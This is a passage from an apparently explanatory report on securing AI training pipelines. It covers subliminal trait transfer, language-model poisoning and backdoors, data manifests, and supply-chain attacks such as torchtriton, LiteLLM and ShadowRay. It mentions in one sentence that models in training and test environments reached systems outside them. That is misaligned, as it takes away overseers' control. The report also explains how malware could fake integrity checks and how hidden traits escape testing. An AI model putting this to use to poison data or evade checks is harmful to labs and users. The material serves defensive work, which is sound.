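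The effect can also outlast several rounds of training. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained an open model with 7 billion weights to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. They discarded any answer that contained letters, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. They repeated this process for ten generations of students in three separate chains. When asked to choose an animal, the first generation mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The researchers had picked two of the three chains because an unusually large share of the teacher's answers passed the filter, so the trait might fade sooner in other chains.

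The tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls when Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Measurements of the students' internal activity still showed the trait. A lab that tested them only without the system prompt would have wrongly concluded that the trait was gone.

It's unclear how far these results apply to ordinary training. Most experiments on open models used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to this method, and according to Vo and colleagues, the effect disappeared in that study when the researchers trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) instead proposes that the student learns to reproduce a fixed shift in the teacher's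 internal activity. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so that result doesn't show whether the effect depends on LoRA. Nature Asia adds that the traits in the original study were simple, such as favourite animals.

The invented run trains all the model's weights, mostly on text that people wrote, so the current evidence gives little reason to expect subliminal learning. The risk is higher if another team later fine-tunes the model with LoRA on data from one of its own copies. Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student needed to share a starting model or behave very similarly. Vo and colleagues cite later work in which ordinary text, rather than numbers, carried a trait between different kinds of model. Using a teacher from another family therefore lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

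Neither digests nor content filters can detect this problem, so the lab has to rely on lineage, a record of which model wrote the data and what instructions it had at the time. In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the teacher its trait through a system prompt or by altering its internal activity as it ran. Its weights were identical to those of an ordinary copy, so a manifest with only the digest of the weights would have missed the difference. If a teacher later turns out to be compromised, the lab can use lineage to find all the data it wrote, the models trained on that data and the data those models wrote in turn. This doesn't work for model-written text collected from the web, because the lab doesn't know which model produced it.

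### When the poison is already in the manifest

The main objection to manifests is that they preserve poisoned data along with clean data. In the gibberish experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work. If that many are in the shards when the lab hashes them, every later hash check will still pass. A manifest can't prevent this attack, but it makes the damage much easier to deal with once somebody discovers the poison.

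Suppose eight months after the run, a security firm reports that a website served poisoned pages throughout March. The lab searches its manifest for that site and month and finds 250 documents. It then searches the manifests of other runs for the same digests, and its registry for models that other teams built on the affected one. It should also search the training text itself, because other sites may have copied the pages with small changes that give them different digests. Without a manifest, the lab would have to suspect every model it had trained on web data since March.

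The recovered documents may contain the trigger, so the lab can test whether the model reacts to it. They can also provide the examples that, according to Kaneko's result, a defender needs to learn the trigger rule. If the backdoor works, the lab can train against that specific behaviour, which is how Souly and colleagues nearly removed their language-switching backdoor. The lab can do this only if it kept the data, since nobody can recover a document from its digest.

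If targeted training isn't enough, the lab can remove the poisoned documents and retrain. The sampling order shows which checkpoints were saved before the model trained on any of them. With 250 documents at random positions in a single pass, the first would come on average after 0.4% of the run, so the lab would have to repeat nearly all of it. If all the documents came from a source added for the last tenth of the run, the lab could resume from the checkpoint saved just before that and repeat only 10%. For a low-risk model, the lab might decide that retraining isn't worth the cost and instead restrict what the model can do.

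### Government guidance

Government advice covers much of the same ground. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (May 2025) with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the document to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

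The guidance tells dataset publishers to attach a digest to all raw data and to download the data again periodically to check for changes. It tells users to discard anything that doesn't match its digest, sign the dataset when they take it in, and record every later change in a signed database. If this database fails a certificate check at the start of a training run, users should abort the run and audit the data. Aborting at launch loses little work, but if one shard fails a check two weeks into the example run, the lab might prefer to pause, restore the shard from a backup and check that the model hasn't read any other altered files.

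The agencies recommend that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data properly should not use it until better ways to establish trust exist. They admit that filtering out poisoned data at this scale is a "best-effort endeavor".

Some of the other advice from NSA and its partners now looks doubtful. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues' later results with the gibberish backdoor suggest that this does little good. They also treat abrupt changes in a model's performance as a sign of attack and gradual ones as a sign that the world has changed, but a backdoor causes neither until somebody uses the trigger.

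### Deletion requests

A writer may ask a lab to delete an article from its training data, so the lab has to find out whether the article is there. Research that Akgül and colleagues cite found that testing a model can't reliably confirm or rule out the use of a particular record. If the lab has a manifest that lists every document, it can search the manifest for the article's web address.

Deleting the article changes the shard that contains it. If the manifest lists only shards, the old digest can no longer be used to verify the shard's other documents, even though about 4,000 of them are unchanged. If the manifest lists individual documents, the lab can delete the article, keep its digest as a placeholder, and still verify everything else against the old root. The lab then creates a new manifest without the article for future runs. It should also block the article's address, or the next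 crawl may collect it again.

A digest can reveal the contents of a short text. If a record contains only a name and a phone number, an outsider with the digest can hash likely combinations until one matches. The lab can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, and deleting that number when it deletes the record. NSA and its partners recommend an append-only database "where feasible" but accept that organisations may need to delete old material.

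None of this changes a model already trained on the article. The lab can use the manifest to identify those models, and then has to decide, partly on legal grounds, whether to retrain them.

### Data that arrives during the run

A lab can't list data before launch if the data doesn't exist yet. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers during the run, a person or program grades them, and the training code uses the results to adjust the weights. Chaudhuri and colleagues also mention datasets that grow continuously, such as anonymised search logs, and say these may need a more specialised approach.

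One solution is to build the manifest during the run. The lab saves incoming data in blocks and adds each block's digest to the manifest before the training code can read the block. For reinforcement learning, the entry also identifies the checkpoint that generated the answers, the set of questions and the version of the grading program. Each time the job saves a checkpoint, it computes a new Merkle root for all the data so far and stores the root with the checkpoint. C2PA similarly recommends that the record for each checkpoint list the previous checkpoint and the training data.

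The list must also be complete, and Chaudhuri and colleagues compare three ways to ensure that it is. A lab can add logging to the libraries that load data, but this misses any files read without those libraries. Storage logs capture every read, but engineers often struggle to match them to particular datasets. The third option is to run the job in a sandbox that blocks access to anything outside the manifest and records everything the job reads. This gives the best protection, but only if every team uses it.

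## Pinned dependencies: fixing the code that runs

A data manifest is of little use if the code that reads the data is malicious. Any library that a training job runs can alter the data in memory, change the weights or copy credentials. Pinning a dependency fixes which version of it the job may use. Some pins are much stricter than others, and in March 2026 the strictness of users' pins determined who received a malicious release of a popular AI library.

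### Four kinds of pin

Suppose the training code in the invented run uses a package called shardreader to unpack its shards. The package's maintainer publishes it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public repository of Python packages, and the lab installs it with pip, Python's standard installer. The lab could pin shardreader in four ways.

| Kind of pin | What the lab writes down | What pip can install |
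|---|---|---|
| Version range | `shardreader>=2.1,<3` | Any 2.x release from 2.1 on, including one published a minute ago |
| Exact version | `shardreader==2.1.4` | Any file that the index offers under that version number |
| Exact digest | Version 2.1.4 and its SHA-256 digest | Only a file with that digest |
| Digest plus verified source | The same, plus the repository that the file should come from | Only that file, after a separate check that the repository's build produced it |

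An attacker steals the maintainer's publishing token and uploads a malicious version 2.1.5. If the lab specifies a version range, it installs that version the next time it sets up a machine. The hypothetical training run lasts several weeks and restarts after crashes, so a job that reinstalls its packages at each start could pick up the malicious version halfway through training.

Pinning the exact version 2.1.4 keeps 2.1.5 out. However, one release can contain many files, for different operating systems and Python versions. The attacker could add a malicious file to release 2.1.4, and pip would choose it if it suited the lab's machines better than the original.

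In July 2026, PyPI partly closed this gap by rejecting new files for releases older than 14 days (PyPI, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). Its staff knew of no attack that had added files to an old release. Some maintainers had used late uploads to support new versions of Python, but only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had done so for Python 3.14 after more than 14 days. PyPI advises users not to depend on the limit yet, because they have no standard way to check whether a release is closed. The limit also doesn't prevent an attacker from adding files to a release in its first 14 days.

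With a digest pin, pip hashes each file it downloads and stops if the digest doesn't match the pin. But if the lab first pins shardreader on the day of the attack, it will record the digest of the malicious file. The lab can catch this by requiring a statement, signed by the maintainer's build service, that the service built the file from a particular commit (a saved state of the repository). The attacker uploaded 2.1.5 directly, without such a statement, so the lab's check rejects it. The check would still accept a malicious file if the attacker had changed the repository or compromised the build service.

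### Lockfiles, images and pipeline actions

The lab chose shardreader, which makes it a direct dependency. Shardreader depends on a compression library, which depends on other libraries. These are indirect dependencies, and they usually far outnumber the direct ones. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) examined JavaScript projects on GitHub and found that the median project had 11 direct and 150 indirect dependencies, excluding tools that only its developers used.

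If the lab pins shardreader but not the compression library, new code can still enter through that library. A lockfile prevents this by listing every direct and indirect dependency with its exact version and digest. A tool works out the list once, and all later installations use it. Python tools have long had their own lockfile formats, and pylock.toml is the standard format meant to replace them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes pip's support for it as experimental. It also warns that the popular command `pip freeze` does not produce a lockfile, because its output has version numbers but no digests.

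Container images have the same weakness. The owner of a tag such as "trainer:latest" can move it to a different image at any time, whereas an image's digest identifies its exact contents. Automated pipelines on GitHub use actions, which are ready-made steps that other people publish. A pipeline can refer to an action by a tag, which the publisher can move, or by a commit hash, which identifies the exact contents.

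A training job also runs a good deal of code that no Python lockfile lists.

| Code | Why the lockfile misses it | How the lab can fix it in place |
|---|---|---|
| System libraries | The operating system's own installer supplies them | Use a container image identified by its digest |
| GPU drivers | They belong to the host machine, and all its containers share them | Install one approved driver everywhere and check its version at launch |
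| Compiled kernels (small programs that run on the GPU) | Some libraries compile them during the run and save copies for reuse | Fix the compiler and give each job an empty folder for the copies |
| Code downloaded with a model | Some models come with Python files, which the loading library fetches from the model's repository | Fix the repository by commit and review the files |

The simplest approach is to build one image from the lockfile, test it and refer to it by its digest for the whole run. Rebuilding the image from the same instructions may give a different result, since those instructions often install the newest system libraries. The drivers have to be handled separately because they are outside the container.

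### The torchtriton attack

PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, comes in stable releases and in nightly builds with the latest changes. In late 2022, the nightly builds for Linux depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own index. Somebody then uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, an attack that security researchers call dependency confusion. PyPI took precedence when pip searched both indexes, so pip installed the malicious package.

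PyTorch reported that anyone who installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December 2022 received the malicious package. It collected the machine's name, the user's name and the environment variables, which often contain credentials. It also read the user's SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and the first 1,000 files in the home directory, skipping any larger than about 100 kB. It sent all this to the attacker through encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that turn domain names into network addresses. The malware ran only if a program imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default.

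PyTorch's developers learned of the attack on the afternoon of 30 December. They removed the affected builds, renamed the dependency and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack. Wiz (2022), a cloud security company, reports that the uploader denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, but the victims had no way to confirm this.

A digest recorded from PyTorch's own index would have made pip reject the stranger's file. But people use nightly builds to get the newest code, so many would not have already recorded a digest for the version they wanted. A lab can avoid the confusion between indexes by installing every package from a single internal index that it controls.

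### How a security scanner compromised LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use models from many providers. The attack on it started in Trivy, an open-source security scanner maintained by Aqua Security. The company's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February 2026, when intruders exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's pipeline and stole a privileged token. The Trivy team replaced its credentials in early March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. They also moved 76 of the 77 version tags on trivy-action, the GitHub action that runs the scanner.

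Each moved tag now pointed to a malicious commit that copied the original's author, date and message. The malware stole credentials and then ran the real scan, so users saw the output they expected. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the moved tags, so Aqua Security recommends trusting only the full commit hash.

Even a commit pin sometimes failed. GitHub's security advisory *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) explains that versions of trivy-action from before 9 April 2025 called a second action, setup-trivy, by its tag, which the attackers had also moved. A user who had pinned one of these versions by commit got a safe copy of trivy-action, which then fetched the malicious setup-trivy. Users who had pinned the Trivy container image by digest were safe.

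LiteLLM's pipeline ran the scanner Trivy without a pin. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), every step of the pipeline shared one environment, which also held the credentials for publishing releases. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, believe the compromised scanner read those credentials. PyPI blames a movable reference to Trivy's GitHub action, whereas Dholakia and Jaff blame an unpinned Trivy package on CircleCI, a different pipeline service. A strict pin recorded before the attack would have helped in either case.

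On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, followed 13 minutes later by 1.82.8. Neither version had a matching release in the project's GitHub repository. Both searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, and sent what they found to the attackers.

Reports differ on how long these versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis by a company that used the library, gives 46. PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. It also counted over 119,000 downloads, compared with 46,996 in FutureSearch's shorter period. PyPI's figures should be the most reliable because it runs the index, but FutureSearch used PyPI's public download records, and neither explains the difference. Some of the downloads probably went to mirrors and automated scanners, so the number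 of infected machines may be much lower.

Two figures suggest that pins were rare. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time took the newest version. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM, of which 2,054 (88%) allowed the malicious versions. Of the rest, 209 pinned an exact safe version and 74 set an upper limit that happened to exclude the malicious ones.

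A lockfile made before the attack protected anyone who installed from it, even if the packages in it declared loose version ranges. LiteLLM's official container image was also unaffected because, according to LiteLLM, it has pinned dependencies and doesn't rely on the compromised PyPI packages.

The company then pinned its GitHub Actions, began pinning the rest of its pipeline and planned a waiting period before upgrades. Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) report that attackers still published another malicious version through its release pipeline in October 2026.

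### Code that runs whenever Python starts

The malware in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran only when a program imported the library's proxy server, so many users of that version were not affected. Version 1.82.8 added a file called litellm_init.pth. Python reads every .pth file in its package directory each time it starts. These files mostly tell Python where to look for more packages, but they can also contain code, which Python runs before the user's program. According to FutureSearch, installing 1.82.8 with pip was enough to set off the malware, because pip is a Python program.

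A mistake by the attackers exposed the malware. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how a plugin in an engineer's code editor installed LiteLLM as an indirect dependency. The .pth file started a second Python process to steal credentials. That process read the same file and started another, and so on until the machine crashed.

Startup files are especially dangerous on training machines where several teams use one Python installation on a shared disk. If an engineer installs an evaluation tool that depends on a malicious package, the package's startup file will run in every team's jobs, including those that never use the tool. A run on 256 GPUs typically starts at least one Python process per GPU, and the malware would run in all of them with whatever access the job has.

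The malware also runs before the training code can check anything. It could replace Python's hash function with one that returns the expected digest for every shard, so the data manifest would appear to match whatever data the job read. A program outside the job's Python environment should therefore repeat the check.

An infection can also spread beyond the job. Version 1.82.8 looked for an access token for Kubernetes, software that many companies use to distribute jobs across a cluster. FutureSearch reports that if the malware found one, it read all of the cluster's secrets and tried to start a privileged container on every machine. A lab can reduce the risk by giving each job its own read-only image and comparing the .pth files in a new image with a short list of expected ones.

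### Evidence against pinning

*Pinning Is Futile*, by He and colleagues, examines what happens when a project pins only its direct dependencies to exact versions. Despite its title, it doesn't reject lockfiles. The researchers took 10,000 packages from npm, the JavaScript registry, and 10,000 other GitHub projects that used npm. They reconstructed each project's dependencies on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023, once with its real version ranges and once with every direct dependency pinned.

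They measured exposure by counting floating dependencies, the links through which a new version could enter automatically. On average, pinning reduced these from 432 to 428, or about 1%. The effect depended on the total number of dependencies, n. If F is the number of floating dependencies, pinning changed it as follows:

change in ln(F + 1) = −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(n)

For a project with 161 dependencies, this gives about 9% fewer floating ones. The benefit shrinks as n grows and disappears at n = 498 (the rounded figures above give a slightly lower number). Above that, pinning increased exposure, and about 26% of the GitHub projects were this large.

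The increase comes from how npm handles shared libraries. When two packages need the same library, npm tries to find one version that suits both. If a pin forces one of them to use an old version, npm may have to install two versions of the library, each with further dependencies. Python's pip installs only one version of each package. He et al. expect pinning direct dependencies in systems with this restriction to have little benefit but not to increase exposure. Their study counted possible entry points, not actual attacks.

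They recommend that application developers use a lockfile, as 44% of the GitHub projects in their sample did. A training job counts as an application because nobody installs it as part of another program. Their criticism applies more to the maintainer of shardreader, whose lockfile has no effect on the people who install the package. In another simulation, pinning and careful review by the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages cut the average spread of a malicious update across npm by 30%. If packages could pass their full lists of pinned dependencies on to users, the reduction would be about 76%. Both figures assume that the maintainers notice every malicious update and install every good one at once.

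The problem of old versions is harder to avoid. In the main simulation, pinning raised the average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities from 2.13 to 2.70 per project, and the average number of outdated direct dependencies from 5.96 to 8.78. This is close to a worst case, because He and colleagues assumed that nobody updated a pin all year. But a lockfile also freezes indirect dependencies, so a neglected lockfile could become outdated even faster.

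How soon the invented lab should fix a vulnerable library depends on which job uses it. The cleaning job reads text from strangers' websites, so a flaw in the library that processes web pages could let one of those strangers take over the job. The lab should fix that flaw quickly. The training job reads only approved shards. If it also has no internet access, most flaws in its libraries can probably wait until the run ends.

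### Waiting before an upgrade

When a lab first locks a package, it has no earlier digest to check the file against, and the same is true of each upgrade, so the risk depends on how often the lab upgrades. A lab that updates its lockfile once a month, at a random moment, has about a 0.35% chance of doing so during an attack that lasts 2 hours and 32 minutes, PyPI's figure for the LiteLLM attack. For the five days of the torchtriton attack, the chance is about 17%. A pipeline that installs the newest version every hour would have installed the malicious package in both attacks. Deleting a malicious file from PyPI doesn't help a lab that already has a copy in a container image or on an internal index.

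A waiting period, or dependency cooldown, makes the installer ignore releases that are only a few days old. The Python installers pip and uv both have a setting for this. SecurityWeek's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Boost Supply Chain Security* reports that GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes upgrades to programmers, now waits at least three days by default. Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* quotes GitHub's explanation that most of these attacks are over by then.

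The recent attacks largely support this. They include one on Telnyx, another PyPI package that attackers compromised after the Trivy breach.

| Malicious code | Time available | Would a three-day wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 40 minutes to 2.5 hours | Yes |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | About 3 hours | Yes |
| Telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
| Trivy images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | About 10 hours | Yes |
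| Moved tags on trivy-action | About 12 hours | Not if the tool relied on the commits' dates, which the attackers had copied from old releases |
| torchtriton | About 5 days | Only in the first three days |

The table can't include attacks that nobody has noticed, so these cases are not a fair sample. He and colleagues cite research from 2020 in which malicious packages took an average of 209 days to remove. Attacks on popular packages are probably noticed sooner, but an attacker could write malware that does nothing for its first two weeks.

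Another objection is that somebody has to install a release before anyone can discover what is wrong with it. Willison (2026) calls cooldowns perhaps the best defence at present, but notes that they rely on someone else spotting the attack. FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM malware because it crashed a machine that had just installed the new version, and that crash would have come three days later if everyone had waited three days to install.

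However, security researchers can detect malicious packages without waiting for victims, because they scan new packages on PyPI as they appear. PyPI also quarantined Telnyx automatically after people it trusts reported it. A delay gives researchers time to find and report malicious packages, even if every ordinary user waits. The objection is stronger for obscure packages that few researchers examine.

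Waiting also delays security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, exempt these from the wait by default, and a pip user can override the wait for one package. The invented lab could wait longer than most, perhaps two weeks, because it keeps the same image for the whole run and seldom needs a newly released feature.

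## Isolated runners and least privilege

Pinning doesn't help if the pinned version was already malicious when the lab approved it. Isolation limits what that code can do once it is running. It applies to the runner, the machine, container or cluster job that executes a step of the pipeline, and it has three separate properties:

- One job cannot affect another that is running at the same time.
- A job leaves nothing behind for the next one.
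- A job cannot reach systems or data that it doesn't need.

A runner can have one of these and lack the others. For example, a newly installed machine carries nothing over from earlier jobs but may still have open access to the internet.

Least privilege means giving each job only the access it needs, for only as long as it needs it. This overlaps with isolation, but a lab can have either one alone. Suppose a training job runs on its own machines, which the lab wipes afterwards and which can connect only to the storage system. The job is well isolated, but if its account can overwrite data shards as well as read them, a malicious library can alter the data for every later run. An evaluation job, by contrast, might have permission to read one checkpoint and nothing else, but run in a container on the same machine as the job that signs models. Its permissions are minimal, but it is poorly isolated,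 and a flaw in the container software could give it the signing job's access too.

### Permissions for each job

The invented run has five jobs. The table shows what each one needs.

| Job | Can read | Can write | Network | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingest | List of approved sources | New files of raw text | Public web and raw-text storage | An account that can add raw files but not replace them |
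| Filter | Raw text and cleaning scripts | New shards and their manifest | Storage only | An account that cannot change raw text or older shards |
| Train | Approved shards, settings, container image and its own checkpoints | New checkpoints and logs | Storage and the run's other machines | An account for this run alone |
| Evaluate | One checkpoint and the test data | Test results | Storage only | An account that cannot change checkpoints |
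| Sign | The finished checkpoint, its test results and the approval | A signature and a registry entry | Storage, signing service and registry | The only account that can request a signature |

Only the ingest job connects to the open web, and it has no access to the weights. An attacker who takes it over can still add poisoned text, but can't copy the model or alter older data. Each job's account should also use credentials that expire soon after the job ends.

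The training job should not hold the signing key, because malicious code would have many chances to steal it. A run on 256 GPUs, at eight per machine, occupies 32 machines. Over three weeks, that is about 16,000 machine-hours during which every library in the image could read the key. A thief could then sign any file, including a model trained elsewhere, long after the run had finished.

The signing job only has to hash 14 GB of weights, which takes about 14 seconds at 1 GB per second, and check the evidence that the model is ready for release. It never has to load the model, which matters because some model files can run code when a program opens them. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that several freely shared models in 2023 and early 2024 contained code that could steal data or open a backdoor on the user's machine.

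A separate signing job won't stop a malicious library from altering the weights during training, but it limits the damage to that run, because the attacker can't sign anything else. SLSA's higher levels similarly require that build steps have no access to signing keys.

### What earlier jobs leave behind

PyTorch runs automated tests on proposed changes to its code. GitHub provides machines for these tests, but PyTorch also connected some of its own, known as self-hosted runners. SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* describes how security researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski broke into these machines in 2023 and later disclosed the weakness.

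PyTorch required approval before running tests on newcomers' changes, but not on changes from anyone whose earlier work it had accepted. Researchers qualified for this exemption by correcting a typo, then proposed a change whose tests ran their own program. PyTorch did not wipe the machines between jobs, so the program was still there when more privileged jobs ran, and the researchers could copy those jobs' credentials.

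According to SecurityWeek, the stolen credentials gave access to more than 93 repositories, and Stawinski says the two could have uploaded malicious PyTorch releases. They reported the problem to Meta instead and received a $5,000 reward. They also found thousands of other repositories with the same weakness.

A machine that exists for only one job would have stopped the attack at this point, because the researchers' program would have disappeared before a privileged job started. Requiring approval for every outsider's change would have helped only if the reviewer had noticed the malicious part. Narrower credentials would have reduced the damage in either case.

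Like PyTorch's self-hosted runners, the machines in a GPU cluster are reused across jobs. They are too expensive to discard after each job, so the lab has to clean them by reinstalling the operating system from a known image and clearing the local disks and GPU memory. These steps leave firmware, the built-in software that starts the hardware, unchanged, so the lab has to check it separately.

Even a new machine can inherit files through a cache, which stores downloads and intermediate results so that later jobs don't have to repeat work. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python package for computer-vision models, in December 2024 by targeting the cache that its release builds used. The build took in the malicious code, and the project's own pipeline published it, although the attackers had no publishing token at that stage.

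A second round of malicious releases used an old PyPI token that was still available to the pipeline. The project had already moved to publishing with short-lived credentials, so it probably no longer needed the token. The pipeline therefore failed on both isolation, because of the shared cache, and least privilege, because of the leftover token. Fixing only one of these problems would not have prevented all four malicious versions released across the two rounds.

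PyPI advises against shared caches in release builds. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026), a review of attacks on build pipelines, identifies caches that jobs with different levels of trust can share as a recurring cause. It adds that such features are working as designed, so a bug fix won't remove them.

GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that certain jobs that untrusted people can trigger can no longer write to the shared cache, though they can still read it. This would probably have blocked the route into Ultralytics. But release jobs can still read the cache, so they remain exposed if an attacker compromises a job that can write to it.

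In the invented run, the lab can safely cache files whose digests it has already approved, such as shards and packages, if each job checks a file's digest before using it. GPU kernels that a library compiles during the run have no approved digest, so the lab should either compile them once in a trusted job and record their digests, or keep them out of the shared cache.

### When jobs share a machine

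Containers are a weaker barrier than virtual machines. Each container has its own files and libraries, but all the containers on a machine share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through another layer to reach the host.

GPU jobs add another weak point because a container needs privileged software on the host to use the GPU. Many cloud AI services use NVIDIA's Container Toolkit for this. *NVIDIAScape*, by the security company Wiz, describes a flaw in the toolkit that let a malicious container take full control of the host. On a shared machine, the attacker could then have read or altered every other customer's data and models.

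Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA announced a fix 59 days later, on 15 July. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, the official record of the flaw, includes a CISA assessment from 18 July that lists no known exploitation. That assessment offers limited reassurance because it came only three days after the announcement. Wiz had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit the year before, and had used other container escapes to reach sensitive customer data at the cloud services Replicate and DigitalOcean.

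The malicious code arrived inside a container image, so keeping the machine off the public internet would not have prevented the attack. A lab that runs only images it has built and pinned is much safer than a cloud service that accepts any customer's image, but pinning can't protect a lab from another customer on the same hardware.

Wiz recommends designing systems as if such flaws exist and putting at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine, between customers. For the invented run, the simplest solution is to reserve all 32 machines, which adds little expense because the run needs every GPU in them anyway. Reserving whole machines is less practical for evaluation jobs that use one GPU each, so these should run in separate virtual machines.

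### What a job can reach

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs across many machines, and AI companies often use it for training. Anyone who can reach a Ray cluster's job-submission page can run code on the cluster without logging in. Ray's developers don't regard this as a flaw, because they intended Ray for closed networks. They tell users to enforce security and isolation outside the cluster.

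Many users have left their Ray servers open to the internet. In March 2024, the security company Oligo described ShadowRay, a campaign in which attackers took over thousands of these servers, used them to mine cryptocurrency, and stole secrets and data. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports a second campaign, in which attackers used Ray's own scheduler to run their program on every machine in a cluster. By then, Oligo counted over 200,000 exposed Ray servers, though some were decoys set up by researchers, and an exposed server has not necessarily been breached.

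To avoid notice, the attackers limited their use of the processors to about 60% and hid their GPU work from Ray's dashboard, which showed the GPUs as idle. On one victim's machines, their remote connections lasted from September until 2 November 2025, one of them for six weeks, twice as long as the invented run. The attackers mainly wanted computing power, but the same access could have let them replace a checkpoint.

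A login and a private network would have kept these attackers out. Separate clusters for separate runs would have limited how far they could spread. Restricting outgoing connections would have made the attack harder to sustain, since the infected machines checked for new instructions every 15 minutes.

The list of permitted addresses has to be short. The ShadowRay attackers kept their malware on GitLab and GitHub, which many build machines need to contact, so a rule that allowed those sites would have let the malware through. If the lab copies everything a training job needs to internal storage beforehand, the job can run without access to most outside addresses. The torchtriton malware sent stolen data out through DNS queries, which a filter on web traffic would miss.

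Many build services don't restrict outgoing connections by default. GitHub (2026) acknowledged in March that this was true of the machines it provides. It announced a firewall that would run outside the virtual machine, where an attacker with full control of the runner couldn't switch it off, and planned a public preview within six to nine months.

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2026), in *New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0*, attribute the second Ray campaign to the group behind the March 2026 attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM. Their best evidence is that one internet address received connections from hijacked Ray clusters and was also used to log in to the GitLab account that hosted the attackers' scripts. They also found that the campaign shared domains and servers with the group's later activity. They can't tell whether the same people were involved throughout or several groups worked closely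 together. If the attribution is right, the same attackers have used both exposed clusters and malicious dependencies, so a lab that fixes only one of these weaknesses is still an attractive target.

In 2026, models acting inside training and test environments reached systems outside them, so the runner must also confine the model. In reinforcement learning, for example, programs the model writes should run in a separate virtual machine without the training job's credentials or network access.

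### Protecting a job from the machine's owner

A lab that rents GPUs usually has to trust the provider. The provider's administrators control the host, and anyone who controls the host can normally read and alter the jobs on it. Confidential computing uses hardware features to reduce the need for this trust. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software can't read. Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs extend this protection by blocking the host from their memory and encrypting data sent between the processor and the GPU.

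Hardware attestation lets the lab check that these protections are on before it hands over anything valuable:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware records digests of its firmware and the first software it loads. That software can then record digests of whatever it loads next, including the job's container image.
2. The processor signs the digests with a key that the lab can trace back to the manufacturer. The GPU produces a similar signed statement about itself.
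3. A server that the lab controls checks the signatures and compares the digests with an approved list.
4. If everything matches, the server releases the key that decrypts the shards and checkpoints.

If a dishonest provider changes the training image, the digest no longer matches and the provider gets only encrypted data. Spoczynski and colleagues use this kind of hardware in Atlas, their system for verifiable training, so outsiders can check which software ran without seeing the lab's data.

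Attestation shows that the approved software started, but it doesn't make that software safe. A malicious library in the approved image runs inside the protected area and can read the decrypted data. The digests also don't cover code loaded later unless the running software records that code too.

The slowdown from this protection depends heavily on the workload. Spoczynski and colleagues cite tests of a system for fine-tuning language models, including Llama 2, in which two forms of Intel's protection slowed the work by less than 10%. A 10% slowdown would add about two days to a three-week run. But those tests used CPUs, while the invented run uses 256 GPUs that exchange updates at every step, and encrypting that traffic could slow training much more. The lab should measure the slowdown on a short multi-GPU job before committing to a full run.

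Atlas also leaves out physical attacks, which several research groups showed to be a practical threat in 2025. In one attack, TEE.fail, researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory modules, watched the encrypted traffic, and recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. With such a key, they could make an unprotected machine look protected, and they showed that this could also undermine the checks on NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

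These attacks need physical access to the hardware, which remote intruders like those in ShadowRay don't have. But a cloud provider has that access, and confidential computing is supposed to guard against the provider. A lab therefore still needs to know where its machines are and who can open them. Attestation remains useful against a provider's ordinary administrators, who may control the host's software but never enter the data centre.

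### How much protection each control gives

RAND, a US research institute, defined five security levels for AI developers in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the kind of attacker that a lab could probably stop. The report focuses on theft of weights, but this pipeline must also prevent tampering, so the controls below match RAND's levels only approximately.

| RAND level | Attackers the lab could probably stop | Runner controls that matter most |
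|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Logins on every cluster and no job-submission pages on the public internet |
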